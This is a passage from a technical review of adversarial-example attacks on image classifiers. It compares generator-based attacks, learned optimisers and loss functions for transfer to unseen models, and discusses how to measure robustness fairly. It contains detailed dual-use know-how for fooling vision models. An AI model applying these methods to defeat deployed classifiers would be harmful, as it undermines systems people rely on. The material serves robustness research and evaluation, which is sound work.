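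A generator can therefore beat PGD on new images, even against a robust classifier. This is consistent with the ceiling on the generator's loss, because PGD had not reached that ceiling. A copy of the leaderboard on the software index Ecosyste.ms shows that later per-image attacks were stronger.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.23% | Public |
| PGD | 93.66% | Public |
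| Optimisation attack | 91.69% | Public |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% | Public |
| Interval attacks | 88.42% | Formerly secret |
| Square Attack | 88.25% | Formerly secret |
| PGD with more varied starting points | 88.13% | Formerly secret |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | 88.00% | Formerly secret |

The lower four results aren't strictly comparable with AdvGAN's. According to the competition's page, *mnist challenge*, the white-box leaderboard uses a second network, which the organisers had kept secret until October 2017. A difference of less than one percentage point could come from the change of network. It is safer to conclude that AdvGAN clearly beat the basic PGD attack of its time, and that better per-image attacks, including a version of PGD with better starting points, have since at least caught up.

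This success is also hard to extend to photographs. MNIST digits are much smaller, so the generator has a simpler mapping to learn, and the perturbation budget is much larger, so it can change each pixel more. The competition closed to new entries in May 2022.

### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. No attack tries them all, and an attack that fails on an image may have missed a perturbation that would fool the classifier, so the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack is easy to verify by checking that the perturbation is within the budget and the prediction is wrong.

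A generator can fail in more ways than PGD because it may be too small, badly trained or applied to images unlike those it was trained on. For example, Baluja and Fischer's perturbation network almost never made the classifier label an image as a volcano, while their whole-image network, which had no fixed limit on distortion, usually fooled the same classifier.

Some defences also make gradients useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding another step with no usable derivative. The classifier may still be easy to fool, but PGD has no useful gradient to follow and the generator has none to train on. When both attacks fail for this reason, the generator's failure is not independent evidence that the classifier is robust.

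AutoAttack was designed to make overestimates of robustness less likely. It runs a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune, and an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Another searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Because it uses no gradients, it can expose a defence that works only by hiding them.

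Even AutoAttack can miss a weakness specific to one defence. To build an adaptive attack, a researcher studies how a particular defence works and designs the attack for it, for example by replacing a rounding step with a smooth approximation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, treats adaptive attacks and AutoAttack as complementary and looks for the best known robust accuracy of each model, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms. A generator can be part of an adaptive attack if the researcher trains it through the smooth approximation.

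A generator's results can be combined with those of other attacks image by image. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 clean images right. The generator fools it on 300 of them and PGD on 400, with 280 fooled by both. Together they fool it on 420, so robust accuracy is at most 43%. PGD alone would have given 45%, and the generator alone 55%. Someone who already has a trained generator can run it first and reject a classifier that does badly. If the classifier does well, the images it still gets right need to be tested with AutoAttack.

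## Adding gradient steps to a generator's output

A user whose generator is too weak can use its output as the starting point for an iterative attack. PGD normally starts from the clean image or a random point nearby, but it can instead take a few steps from the generator's perturbation, $G_\theta(x)$. This makes the attack semi-amortised in Amos's terms. Each step needs a gradient from a classifier, so the attack can no longer run on the generator alone. This matters little in a white-box test, because the user already has the classifier's weights. In a transfer test, the extra steps may fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate, which may be why ten-step I-FGSM did worse than FGSM on VGG-16.

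### A learned starting point

The meta adversarial perturbation (MAP) from Yuan and colleagues is a single pattern $v$ for all images, like a universal perturbation. The difference is that they train $v$ to work well after one more gradient step. With $B$ and $B'$ as two batches of training images, the objective is

$$\max_v\ \sum_B L\big(f,\ B'+v'\big),\qquad v'=v+\alpha\nabla_v L(f,\,B+v).$$

Each round of training computes the adapted pattern $v'$ on the first batch, measures its loss on the second, and updates the start:

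$$v\leftarrow\Pi\big(v+\beta\,\nabla_v L(f,\,B'+v')\big).$$

Because $v'$ contains a gradient, differentiating it exactly requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute. But the inner step in the experiments used only the gradient's sign, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the second-derivative term should vanish.

At attack time, the user adds the learned perturbation $v$ to a new image, then takes one gradient step computed for that image. The control is FGSM, which takes one PGD step from the clean image. Yuan and colleagues tested both on seven undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8. The classifiers' average accuracy on test images was 37.5% under FGSM and 21.5% when the step started from $v$. Starting from $v$ lowered accuracy further than FGSM did by between 7 percentage points (VGG11) and 21 (ResNet18).

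They did not compare MAP with multi-step PGD, but other results suggest that MAP would be the weaker attack. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020), Xiong and Hsieh ran ten PGD steps at the same budget, which reduced accuracy to 0.7% on an undefended VGG-16 and 0.01% on a Wide ResNet. The networks differ, but one step from a learned start seems to close less than half of the gap between FGSM and ten-step PGD.

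MAP takes very little computation, though. A hundred training images were enough for these results, and a start computed on DenseNet121 worked as well across the seven classifiers as a start computed on each classifier itself (21.3% on average). The gradient step still has to use the classifier under attack.

Anyone reproducing MAP should check that $v'$ stays within the budget, because the published algorithm projects $v$ back into it but shows no projection for $v'$. The inner step has size 8 and starts from a pattern that may already reach ±8, so without one a pixel can end up 16 levels from its original value.

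A generator can supply a different starting perturbation for each image. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a three-layer network that takes the image and the sign of its loss gradient and outputs the starting perturbation for one FGSM step. This requires two gradients per image, one for the network's input and one for the FGSM step, so the fair comparison is with two-step PGD.

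### A network that chooses each step

A learned network can also replace PGD's rule for choosing a direction. Jaeckle and Kumar (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks*, do this with AdvGNN. A graph neural network passes information along the edges of a graph, and here the graph is a copy of the attacked classifier, with one node per neuron and the classifier's weights on the edges. Each node receives three kinds of information:

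- the gradient at the current image
- lower and upper bounds on the neuron's value over all allowed perturbations
- the solution to a simplified version of the attack problem.

The nodes exchange information in one forward and one backward sweep, and the input layer's nodes then give the direction of the next step. AdvGNN therefore needs even more access to the classifier than PGD does.

Jaeckle and Kumar designed their method partly in response to generators such as ATNs, GAP and AdvGAN. They argue that purely learned methods often fail where adversarial examples are hard to find, because the architectures of these methods do not reflect the iterative nature of the search. The experiments don't test this claim, since every baseline is iterative.

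The test set was deliberately hard. For each CIFAR-10 image, a long PGD search found roughly the smallest budget that still allowed an adversarial example for a randomly chosen wrong class. All three classifiers were adversarially trained. Each attack had 100 seconds per image, and PGD restarted from a random point every 100 steps until it succeeded or ran out of time. The table shows the share of images on which each attack failed.

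| Classifier | PGD | PGD-style attack with momentum | AdvGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (used to train AdvGNN) | 83.0% | 27.1% | 9.4% |
| Wide (not used in training) | 75.4% | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| Deep (after 15 minutes of fine-tuning) | 80.5% | 47.9% | 43.2% |

AdvGNN beats plain PGD by a wide margin, but momentum alone achieves most of that improvement. Compared with the momentum attack, AdvGNN cut the average time by 67% on the Base classifier, which it was trained on, but by only 23% on Wide and 15% on Deep. The test images were also chosen to be difficult. The differences would be smaller on an ordinary test set, where many images are either easy for every attack or impossible for all of them.

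A learned optimiser is a simpler design. At each step, Xiong and Hsieh feed the gradient $g_t$ into a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory $h_t$ of earlier steps and outputs the next change:

$$(\delta_t,\,h_{t+1})=m_\phi(g_t,h_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi(x_t+\delta_t).$$

The same network handles every pixel value separately, so it has only 120 parameters. The table gives the accuracy of three adversarially trained classifiers under attack.

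| Classifier | 10 PGD steps | 10 learned steps | 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 42.3% | 41.1% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 46.6% | 45.4% | 45.1% |

In all three rows, ten learned steps achieve about four fifths of the improvement that PGD gets from 90 more steps. Part of this gain may come from better step sizes. In a separate MNIST experiment, Xiong and Hsieh used a line search to choose PGD's step size. This lowered the remaining accuracy from 87.3% to 86.1%, but the search needs extra loss evaluations.

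The gains are smaller against a stronger baseline. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a larger recurrent network, with a penalty for update directions far from PGD's. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, 20 learned steps lowered accuracy by about 0.15 points more than 20 PGD steps did.

The same experiment included a convolutional generator based on ATNs, which left accuracy 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than PGD did. It isn't clear whether the generator used a single pass, because the general setting was 20 iterations. If it did, a generator can come very close to PGD on a defended classifier and falls short on a small number of images, as Jaeckle and Kumar's criticism would predict.

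A larger test compared attacks that each used 2,000 forward passes per image, or 20 runs of 100 steps. On a classifier called AWP, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 63.12% accuracy. A loss on raw scores lowered this to 60.50%, and adding more varied starting points lowered it further to 60.10%. The learned optimiser, which also used the varied starts, lowered accuracy to 59.98%. AutoAttack lowered it to 60.04% with 7,400 forward passes. Most of the improvement over basic PGD therefore came from the loss, and very little from learning the steps.

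The learned optimiser has one advantage over a generator, which is that it can be reused across classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained one on four defended classifiers and applied it to twelve, where it did almost as well as optimisers trained separately for each. The optimiser still needs a gradient from the classifier at every step.

Some designs replace gradients with queries to the classifier. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a learned rule proposes the next random change based on how the search has gone so far. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) combines a generator with a query-based attack and uses the classifier's responses to update the generator. Both methods still need access to the classifier during the attack, which a single pass through a generator does not.

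### Running the generator several times

PAR-AdvGAN, from Zhang and colleagues, takes several steps without needing the classifier at attack time. Its generator receives the original image $x_0$ and the latest adversarial image, joined along the colour channels, and outputs the next change:

$$x^t=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t-1}+G(x^{t-1},x_0)\big).$$

Running AdvGAN repeatedly makes the perturbation grow quickly, because the network treats each altered image as a new original. Besides the attack and discriminator terms, PAR-AdvGAN's training loss therefore penalises the size of each change and the distance from the original image $x_0$. Zhang and colleagues trained with ten passes per image and tested with one, two and three. The table shows results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, averaged over seven unseen victim models.

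| Attack | Reported perturbation size | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| PAR-AdvGAN, one pass | 8.3 | 55.6% |
| PAR-AdvGAN, two passes | 9.3 | 66.5% |
| PAR-AdvGAN, three passes | 10.0 | 72.8% |
| AdvGAN, ε = 10 | 8.4 | 31.0% |
| AdvGAN, ε = 14 | 9.9 | 58.0% |
| AdvGAN, ε = 18 | 10.3 | 63.8% |

A single pass beats AdvGAN by almost 25 points at a similar perturbation size, so much of the gain comes from how the generator was trained. The effect of the later passes is uncertain because the perturbation grows with each one, and AdvGAN also improves sharply with a larger perturbation. To separate the effect of additional passes from that of perturbation size, a tester could rescale the one-pass and two-pass perturbations to the size of the three-pass one.

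The comparison with iterative attacks has two more problems. The paper matches attacks on perturbation size, which appears to be measured as the average change per pixel value, but their L∞ limits still differ, with an ε of 16 for PAR-AdvGAN and 9 to 11 for FGSM. The paper also describes only one dataset, of 1,000 photographs, and doesn't give a training/test split, so the success rates may not be for unseen images.

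PAR-AdvGAN reached 335.5 images per second on Inception-v3, compared with 176.5 for FGSM, 42.7 for a momentum attack and 5.5 for PGD. The momentum attack does about the same work per step as PGD but ran almost eight times as fast, so the two almost certainly used different numbers of steps. Judging by FGSM's speed, PGD ran for about 30 steps and the momentum attack for four or five. If the 335.5 figure is for one pass, three passes would reduce the speed to about 112 images per second, which is slower than FGSM.

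### A fair test at equal compute

Giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't make a comparison fair, because some attacks use one forward and one backward pass per step, while others add restarts or search for their own settings (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). *AttackBench* wraps the classifier in code that counts every forward and backward pass and stops the attack at a set limit. It then takes the best adversarial example found, whereas many attack programs return the last one.

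This count omits the generator's own forward pass, which doesn't use the classifier, so that pass has to be added separately. The table counts each forward or backward pass through the classifier as 1 unit and uses the earlier estimate of 6.5 units for a forward pass through the usual ResNet generator when the classifier is ResNet-50.

| Attack | Generator passes | Classifier passes, forward + backward | Total if a generator pass costs 1 | Total if it costs 6.5 |
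|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator pass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 |
| One generator pass, then 5 steps | 1 | 5 + 5 | 11 | 16.5 |
| 50-step PGD | 0 | 50 + 50 | 100 | 100 |

Checking whether the final image fools the classifier adds one forward pass to each row. The totals leave out training.

The combined attack uses far less compute than 50-step PGD, but testing the generator's contribution requires giving both attacks the same compute. With 16.5 units, PGD alone can take eight steps. If it fools ResNet-50 on as many images as the generator followed by five steps, the generator has contributed no more than three extra gradient steps would. The attacks can also be compared at 100 units, which is enough for 50 steps of PGD alone or the generator followed by 46 steps. The generator's better starting point may matter less at this budget, since PGD alone has more steps in which to catch up.

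PGD should also be allowed to divide its steps among restarts. A limit of 100 units allows one run of 50 steps or five runs of 10, and an image counts as fooled if any run succeeds. But random starts can be too alike to add much. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes earlier work in which random starts produced nearly identical classifier outputs, so the restarts gave similar results. Output-diversified initialisation, which produced the varied starts in the AWP test, uses the first few steps to push the classifier's raw scores in a random direction, and those steps also count towards the limit.

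A generator with no random input produces the same starting point for a given image every time, so restarts are useless unless the user adds noise to that starting point and projects the result back into the perturbation budget.

The step size needs tuning for each attack, because a generator often leaves pixels at the edge of the budget. Suppose ε is 10 and a pixel starts at +10 when the best value is −10. Five steps of 2 would only return it to its clean value. The pixel needs steps of at least 4 to cross the range in five steps, whereas PGD from the clean image needs steps of only 2 to reach either edge. Using the same step size for both could hide the benefit of a good starting point.

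Running the swap test on the starting points, followed by the same five gradient steps, shows whether each start has to be tailored to its image. If swapped starts work equally well, a fixed start such as MAP may be enough, and the 6.5 units for the generator pass can be used for three more gradient steps.

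## Training losses that help a generator fool unseen models

A user without access to the victim model's weights can train the generator only against a surrogate. The perturbations then fool the victim only if the generator has learned to exploit something that other networks share with the surrogate. Much of the work on generators since GAP has therefore focused on the training loss.

### Why a loss on the outputs overfits

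A generator trained on the surrogate's class scores only has to change those scores, and many patterns that change them are much less effective on other networks. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator with GAP's loss against each of five ImageNet classifiers and tested it on the other four, at ε = 10. The generator trained on VGG-16 changed VGG-16's prediction for 99.9% of images, but the other models' predictions for only 55.5% on average. (Poursaeed and colleagues reached 80.8% on VGG-16 at the same ε, so part of their shortfall probably came from how they built or trained their generator.) The gap was much smaller with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where the generator changed 96.5% of Inception-v3's predictions and 88.0% of the other models'.

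The usual explanation is that networks compute similar features in their middle layers but combine them into class scores differently. Suppose the surrogate and the victim both recognise cats by fur and pointed ears. The surrogate's cat score is 3 × fur + 1 × ears, and the victim's is 1 × fur + 3 × ears. The perturbation budget lets the generator reduce the features by 2 units in total. Reducing fur by 2 lowers the surrogate's score by 6 but the victim's by only 2. Reducing each feature by 1 lowers both scores by 4. A loss on the surrogate's score favours the first option, which transfers worse.

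A generator can also overfit to its training images. *AIM* (2025) warns that a generator trained on one dataset or one surrogate architecture may produce perturbations that work only in that setting.

### Scores relative to the clean image

The mildest remedy keeps the loss on the outputs. CDA, which Naseer and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the scores of the perturbed image with their change from the clean image:

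$$L_{\text{CDA}}=-H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Z(x')-Z(x)),\,y\big).$$

$Z(x)$ is the list of raw scores, softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and $H$ is the cross-entropy. If the clean scores are (10, 6, 4), with the true class first, and the perturbed scores are (7, 8, 4), the change is (−3, +2, 0). Applying softmax to the change gives the true class a probability of 0.006, for a cross-entropy of 5.1. Applying it to the perturbed scores alone would give a probability of 0.27 and a cross-entropy of 1.3.

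Unlike GAP's loss, this "relativistic" loss initially gives all 999 wrong ImageNet classes the same upward push, because every change is zero before the perturbation has any effect. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes each wrong class in proportion to its current probability, so most of the push goes to the surrogate's runner-up, which may not be another model's runner-up. This difference follows from the formulas, but it's only a possible reason for better transfer.

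The measured benefit is small. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests, the average fooling rate on unseen models was 73.5% with GAP's loss and 76.5% with CDA's. When they instead used a classifier of chest X-rays as the surrogate and tested on ImageNet models, CDA did worse, with 50.0% against 59.0%. (Anyone copying the loss from the comparison table in *NAT* should reverse the subtraction. As printed there, it would raise the score of the true class.)

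### Several surrogates at once

A generator can also train against several surrogates, so that a pattern that fools only one of them earns less. The simplest way, as in GAP's joint training, is to add up the losses on $m$ classifiers:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j\big(f_j(x'),\,y\big).$$

Maximising the summed loss on two surrogates can favour a generator that affects one much more than the other. Cross-entropies of 6 and 1 give a higher sum than 3 and 3, even though the generator that causes them barely disturbs the second surrogate. M3D discourages this outcome by penalising disagreement between its two surrogates.

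### Disturbing the middle layers

Nakka and Salzmann's own method, LTP, does not use the scores at all. It trains the generator to move the surrogate's internal features as far as possible from their values on the clean image:

$$L_{\text{LTP}}=-\big\|f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x')\big\|_2^2,$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ contains the features at layer $\ell$, one for each channel and position. The loss needs no labels, and it doesn't depend on how the surrogate later combines the features into scores. The table shows average fooling rates on the four unseen models.

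| Surrogate | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |

All three losses exceeded 96% on the surrogates, so LTP's advantage is almost entirely in transfer. It was largest where the output losses transferred badly.

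Nakka and Salzmann argue that early filters detect colours and edges, late filters detect whole objects, and middle filters detect textures that many networks have in common. Their direct evidence is pictures of the patterns that most activate individual filters, which look alike across networks. This similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much of the attack's transfer between networks comes from the shared textures.

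Two further experiments fit the explanation. Generators trained on 40,000 comic-book images, still with ImageNet surrogates, fooled the unseen models on 88.6% of photographs on average, slightly more than the 86.8% for generators trained on ImageNet. Training on chest X-rays lowered the rate to 56.7%, so the training images matter if they differ enough from photographs. LTP also made object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene, much less accurate. At ε = 16, generators trained on ImageNet against image classifiers cut the average precision of four detectors from 62.7 to 9.3, while GAP cut it to 14.5.

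LTP's advantage does not extend to every unseen model. *NAT* tested the published LTP generator for VGG-16 on seven vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The generator changed 15.5% of their predictions, compared with 16.0% for GAP and 17.9% for CDA. LTP also barely affected a classifier trained on PGD examples. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate and ε = 16, it raised that classifier's error rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for GAP.

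### A cosine loss on two short vectors

BIA, published in 2022, also disturbs a middle layer, but it minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features:

$$L_{\text{BIA}}=\frac{f_\ell(x)\cdot f_\ell(x')}{\|f_\ell(x)\|\,\|f_\ell(x')\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a layer's three features have values (4, 3, 0) on the clean image, and one perturbation changes them to (0, 3, 4). The dot product is 4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4 = 9, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. The squared distance used by LTP is 16 + 0 + 16 = 32.

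Another perturbation doubles every feature, to (8, 6, 0). The squared distance is 25, nearly as good under LTP's loss as the previous perturbation, but the cosine is still 1. Doubling all the features often leaves the predicted class unchanged, because the class scores tend to grow together. A cosine loss therefore pushes the generator to change the relative strengths of the features.

### How much the layer matters

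Nakka and Salzmann attack the eighth of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers, after its activation function, and the third of ResNet-152's four main stages. In VGG-16, BIA uses the pooling layer just before the eighth convolutional layer. Nakka and Salzmann chose each layer by training a generator for every block of layers, about five per surrogate. They report that attacks on early layers needed larger perturbations, and that attacks on late layers worked well on the surrogate but transferred badly. The best layer was the same for every victim, so a user has to search only once per surrogate.

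A later test of BIA's loss, combined with an extra term called SCGA, compared VGG-16's five pooling layers. The third layer worked best on unseen ImageNet models, on classifiers for other kinds of image, and on segmentation and detection. This supports using a middle layer when the loss is computed on VGG-16. *NAT* points out that anyone searching for the best layer needs a held-out model to judge transfer, and that this model shouldn't be one of the final victim models.

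A layer that works well in one architecture may have no equivalent at the same position in another. Wu and colleagues tested CDA and BIA with four surrogate models on twelve victim models, including convolutional networks, transformers and one network of another type. The fooling rates below are averages of their results at ε = 10.

| Surrogate | CDA | BIA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.4% | 52.0% |
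| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 75.6% | 26.1% |

BIA beats CDA with the first two surrogates, loses by almost 10 points with DenseNet-169, and fails badly with the transformer. An unsuitable layer may explain part of that failure. Changing CDA's surrogate from VGG-19 to ViT-B/16 gained 30 points, far more than any change of loss did with VGG-19. A user who wants better transfer should try other surrogates before other losses.

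### Attacking one channel at a time

*NAT* starts from the observation that LTP strongly disturbs only a few similar channels. The squared distance that LTP maximises may encourage this, since moving one feature by 8 adds 64 to it, while moving eight features by 1 each adds only 8. But BIA also disturbs only a few similar channels, and it uses a cosine loss, so the squaring can't be the whole cause.

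*NAT*'s remedy is to train a separate generator for each channel $j$ of the layer, which it calls a neuron:

$$L_{\text{NAT}}=-\big\|f_\ell^{\,j}(x)-f_\ell^{\,j}(x')\big\|_2^2.$$

*NAT* did this for all 512 channels of a VGG-16 layer, then ranked the trial generators by how well they transferred to DenseNet-121 to choose the 40 for full training. The next table gives average fooling rates at ε = 10 on the paper's 41 victim models.

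| Victims | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, one generator | NAT, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformers | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

The abstract reports gains of "over 14%" across models and 4% across domains. The first figure matches the average lead over LTP on the 41 models, which is 14.5 percentage points. The cross-domain lead in the table is 3.1 points. One NAT generator reduced average accuracy on the nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars to 40.9%, compared with 44.1% for FACL, the best of the other methods.

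In the "best of 10" column, an image counts as fooled if any of ten perturbations works. The other methods had only one attempt, and an attacker would have to query the victim model to find out which perturbation worked. Only the one-generator column can be compared directly with LTP.

*NAT* attributes that result to attacking one neuron, because disturbing every concept at once involves conflicting goals. The experiments don't separate the effect of attacking one neuron from the effect of selection. LTP's usual pattern resembles the one from the generator for channel 241, so LTP was already attacking roughly one concept, while *NAT* searched 512 candidates for a better one. A fairer control would be to train many LTP generators, with different layers or random starts, and pick the best with the same held-out model.

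DenseNet-121 is also one of the 41 victims. This overlap seems to matter little when all 40 generators are available, because choosing the channels with VGG-16 itself lowered the three averages by at most about 2 points. *NAT* doesn't report the same check for a single generator, where the ranking should matter more. One generator was the best on 23 of the 41 victims, but DenseNet-121 had ranked a different one first.

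The search takes a lot of computation. Its 512 trial runs use as many image passes as 16 full runs, and training the 40 final generators brings the total to the equivalent of 56 full runs. A user who needs only one generator can stop at the equivalent of about 17.

### Transformer features learned without labels

Wu and colleagues' method, dSVA, takes its features from two vision transformers that learned from images without labels. DINO learned to give similar outputs for different views of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in missing patches. A label reduces an image to one category, and Wu and colleagues argue that models trained without labels keep more of the image's content. Naseer and colleagues tested the same idea earlier by training targeted generators on the features of MoCo, another model trained without labels. These generators transferred better than GAP and CDA.

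In each layer of a transformer, every patch produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to decide how much each patch should draw on the values of the others. dSVA takes the keys from DINO and the queries from MAE, both at the second-to-last layer, and minimises

$$L=\lambda\,\cos\big(S\odot k(x),\,S\odot k(x')\big)+(1-\lambda)\cos\big(S'\odot q(x),\,S'\odot q(x')\big).$$

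Here $k$ and $q$ are the keys and queries, $S$ and $S'$ weight each patch by the attention it receives, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The published loss also multiplies both attention maps by 100, but a constant factor cancels out of a cosine. The patch weights would also cancel if the code computed a separate cosine for each patch, so it has to compute a single cosine over all patches.

dSVA had an average fooling rate of 79.5% over the same twelve victim models. That is far above the rates with convolutional surrogates, but only 4 points above CDA with a supervised ViT-B/16, which also did better than dSVA on two of the transformers. Most of dSVA's lead over the older generators therefore comes from using a transformer as the surrogate.

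Wu and colleagues did test the parts of their method:

- **Training without labels.** DINO and MAE both beat the supervised transformer on every victim when the rest of the method stayed the same.
- **Keys and queries.** These transferred better than the layer's full output, with a clearer difference for MAE than for DINO.
- **Depth.** Transfer tended to improve up to the second-to-last layer and fell at the last one, a different pattern from the middle layers of VGG-16.
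- **Attention weights.** They helped when dSVA used DINO or MAE alone, sometimes slightly hurt the joint version, and made the supervised transformer worse.
- **Both models together.** DINO alone averaged 65.1%, MAE alone 66.4%, and the two together 79.5%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the last result to DINO capturing overall shapes and MAE capturing fine textures. Joint training would probably help somewhat with any two different surrogates, so a pair of DINO models from different training runs would be a useful control. The 13.7-point gain is still good evidence for training on more than one surrogate.

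On six adversarially trained classifiers, dSVA averaged 73.3%, compared with 61.1% for CDA on the supervised transformer. Most of these classifiers were trained on examples from single-step attacks, which is a much weaker defence than training on PGD examples.

### Guidance from CLIP

GAMA (2022) and PDCL-Attack (2024) keep a feature loss like BIA's on the surrogate and add a term based on image-text similarity in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP was trained on far more varied data than an ImageNet classifier, so its similarity scores may depend less on the surrogate's classes. Unlike BIA, both methods need the true labels.

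They build on BIA's loss, so comparing them with BIA shows roughly what CLIP adds. The table gives the accuracy under each attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ε = 10. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The columns marked "+ SCGA" are for training with the extra term explained below.

| Loss | ImageNet models | + SCGA | Birds, cars and aircraft | + SCGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 50.3% | 43.4% | 69.9% | 54.8% |
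| LTP | 48.3% | 42.0% | 49.9% | 40.8% |
| BIA | 45.2% | 44.1% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| GAMA | 44.6% | 43.5% | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| FACL | 42.0% | 40.9% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| PDCL-Attack | 42.8% | 42.8% | 43.9% | 43.1% |

GAMA lowers the ImageNet models' accuracy by only 0.6 points more than BIA does, and PDCL-Attack lowers it by 2.3 points more. The differences are larger on birds, cars and aircraft, at 2.5 points for GAMA and 7.2 for PDCL-Attack. FACL, which uses neither CLIP nor labels, does about as well as PDCL-Attack. It also builds on BIA's loss, but works on the image's frequencies, meaning its fine detail and broad shapes. CLIP guidance can therefore help, especially on unfamiliar kinds of image, but it isn't the only way to get that improvement.

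### Steadying the generator's early layers

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe SCGA, a method that changes the generator's internal processing, in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (ICLR 2026). They examined the six residual blocks of the usual ResNet generator and found that the early blocks preserved object outlines better than the later ones. They reasoned that keeping these outlines stable would help the later blocks place the perturbation on the object, the part of the image that different classifiers use.

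To do this, SCGA keeps a second copy of the generator, the teacher, whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the trained generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'_t=\eta\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

With $\eta$ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. An extra loss term keeps the early features of the two copies similar:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{2} w_\ell\,\max\big(0,\ \tau-\cos(g_\ell,\,g'_\ell)\big).$$

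Here $g_\ell$ and $g'_\ell$ are the features of the generator and the teacher after block $\ell$, $w_\ell$ is a learned weight, and $\tau$ is 0.6. If the cosine between the features is 0.5, the block adds 0.1 times its weight to the loss. Above 0.6 it adds nothing, so the features have some room to change. The full loss is BIA's loss plus 0.7 times this term. Adding the term raised training time from 5 hours to 5 hours 40 minutes. The teacher generates the perturbations after training, so the attack takes no extra time.

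SCGA helped the weaker methods most. On the ImageNet models, it lowered the remaining accuracy by a further 6.9 points for CDA and 6.3 for LTP, but by only about 1 point for BIA, GAMA and FACL, and 0.07 for PDCL-Attack. The researchers suggest that SCGA adds less to CLIP-guided methods because they already preserve the broad meaning of the image. That doesn't explain why BIA and FACL, which don't use CLIP, gained about as little as GAMA. The figures are equally consistent with SCGA adding less to any attack that is already strong.

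The evidence also only partly supports the explanation based on stable outlines. Jeong and colleagues measured how well clusters in the generator's features matched the object, and how much this match varied from block to block. Less variation generally went with better transfer. But adding SCGA to LTP increased the variation from 2.59 to 2.98, even though it improved LTP's transfer more than that of any other method except CDA.

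Some of the benefit comes from averaging the generator's weights. On two segmentation networks, averaging without the consistency term lowered the mean score by 0.79 points compared with BIA, and the full method lowered it by 1.35. On two object detectors, averaging alone made no difference, and the full method gained 0.2 points. Averaging takes only a few lines of code, so it's worth trying first.

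SCGA brought bigger gains to two targeted generators after one pass over the training set. M3D's average success rate rose from 61.9% to 70.9%. The rate for CGNC, Fang and colleagues' generator that takes its class codes from CLIP, rose from 4.8% to 18.2%. CGNC's low success rate without SCGA suggests its training was far from finished, so part of the gain may come from faster learning.

Jeong and colleagues also point out that the fooling rate counts an image as fooled even when the attack changes a wrong prediction to the right one. They define the accidental correction rate as the share of originally misclassified images for which this happens. With BIA and SCGA at ε = 10, it was 8.3% on the ImageNet models. Only about a quarter of the images were originally misclassified, so these corrections involve roughly 2% of all images. That won't change a comparison in which one loss leads by 15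 points, but it could matter when the lead is 1 or 2.

### Training against a copy of the victim

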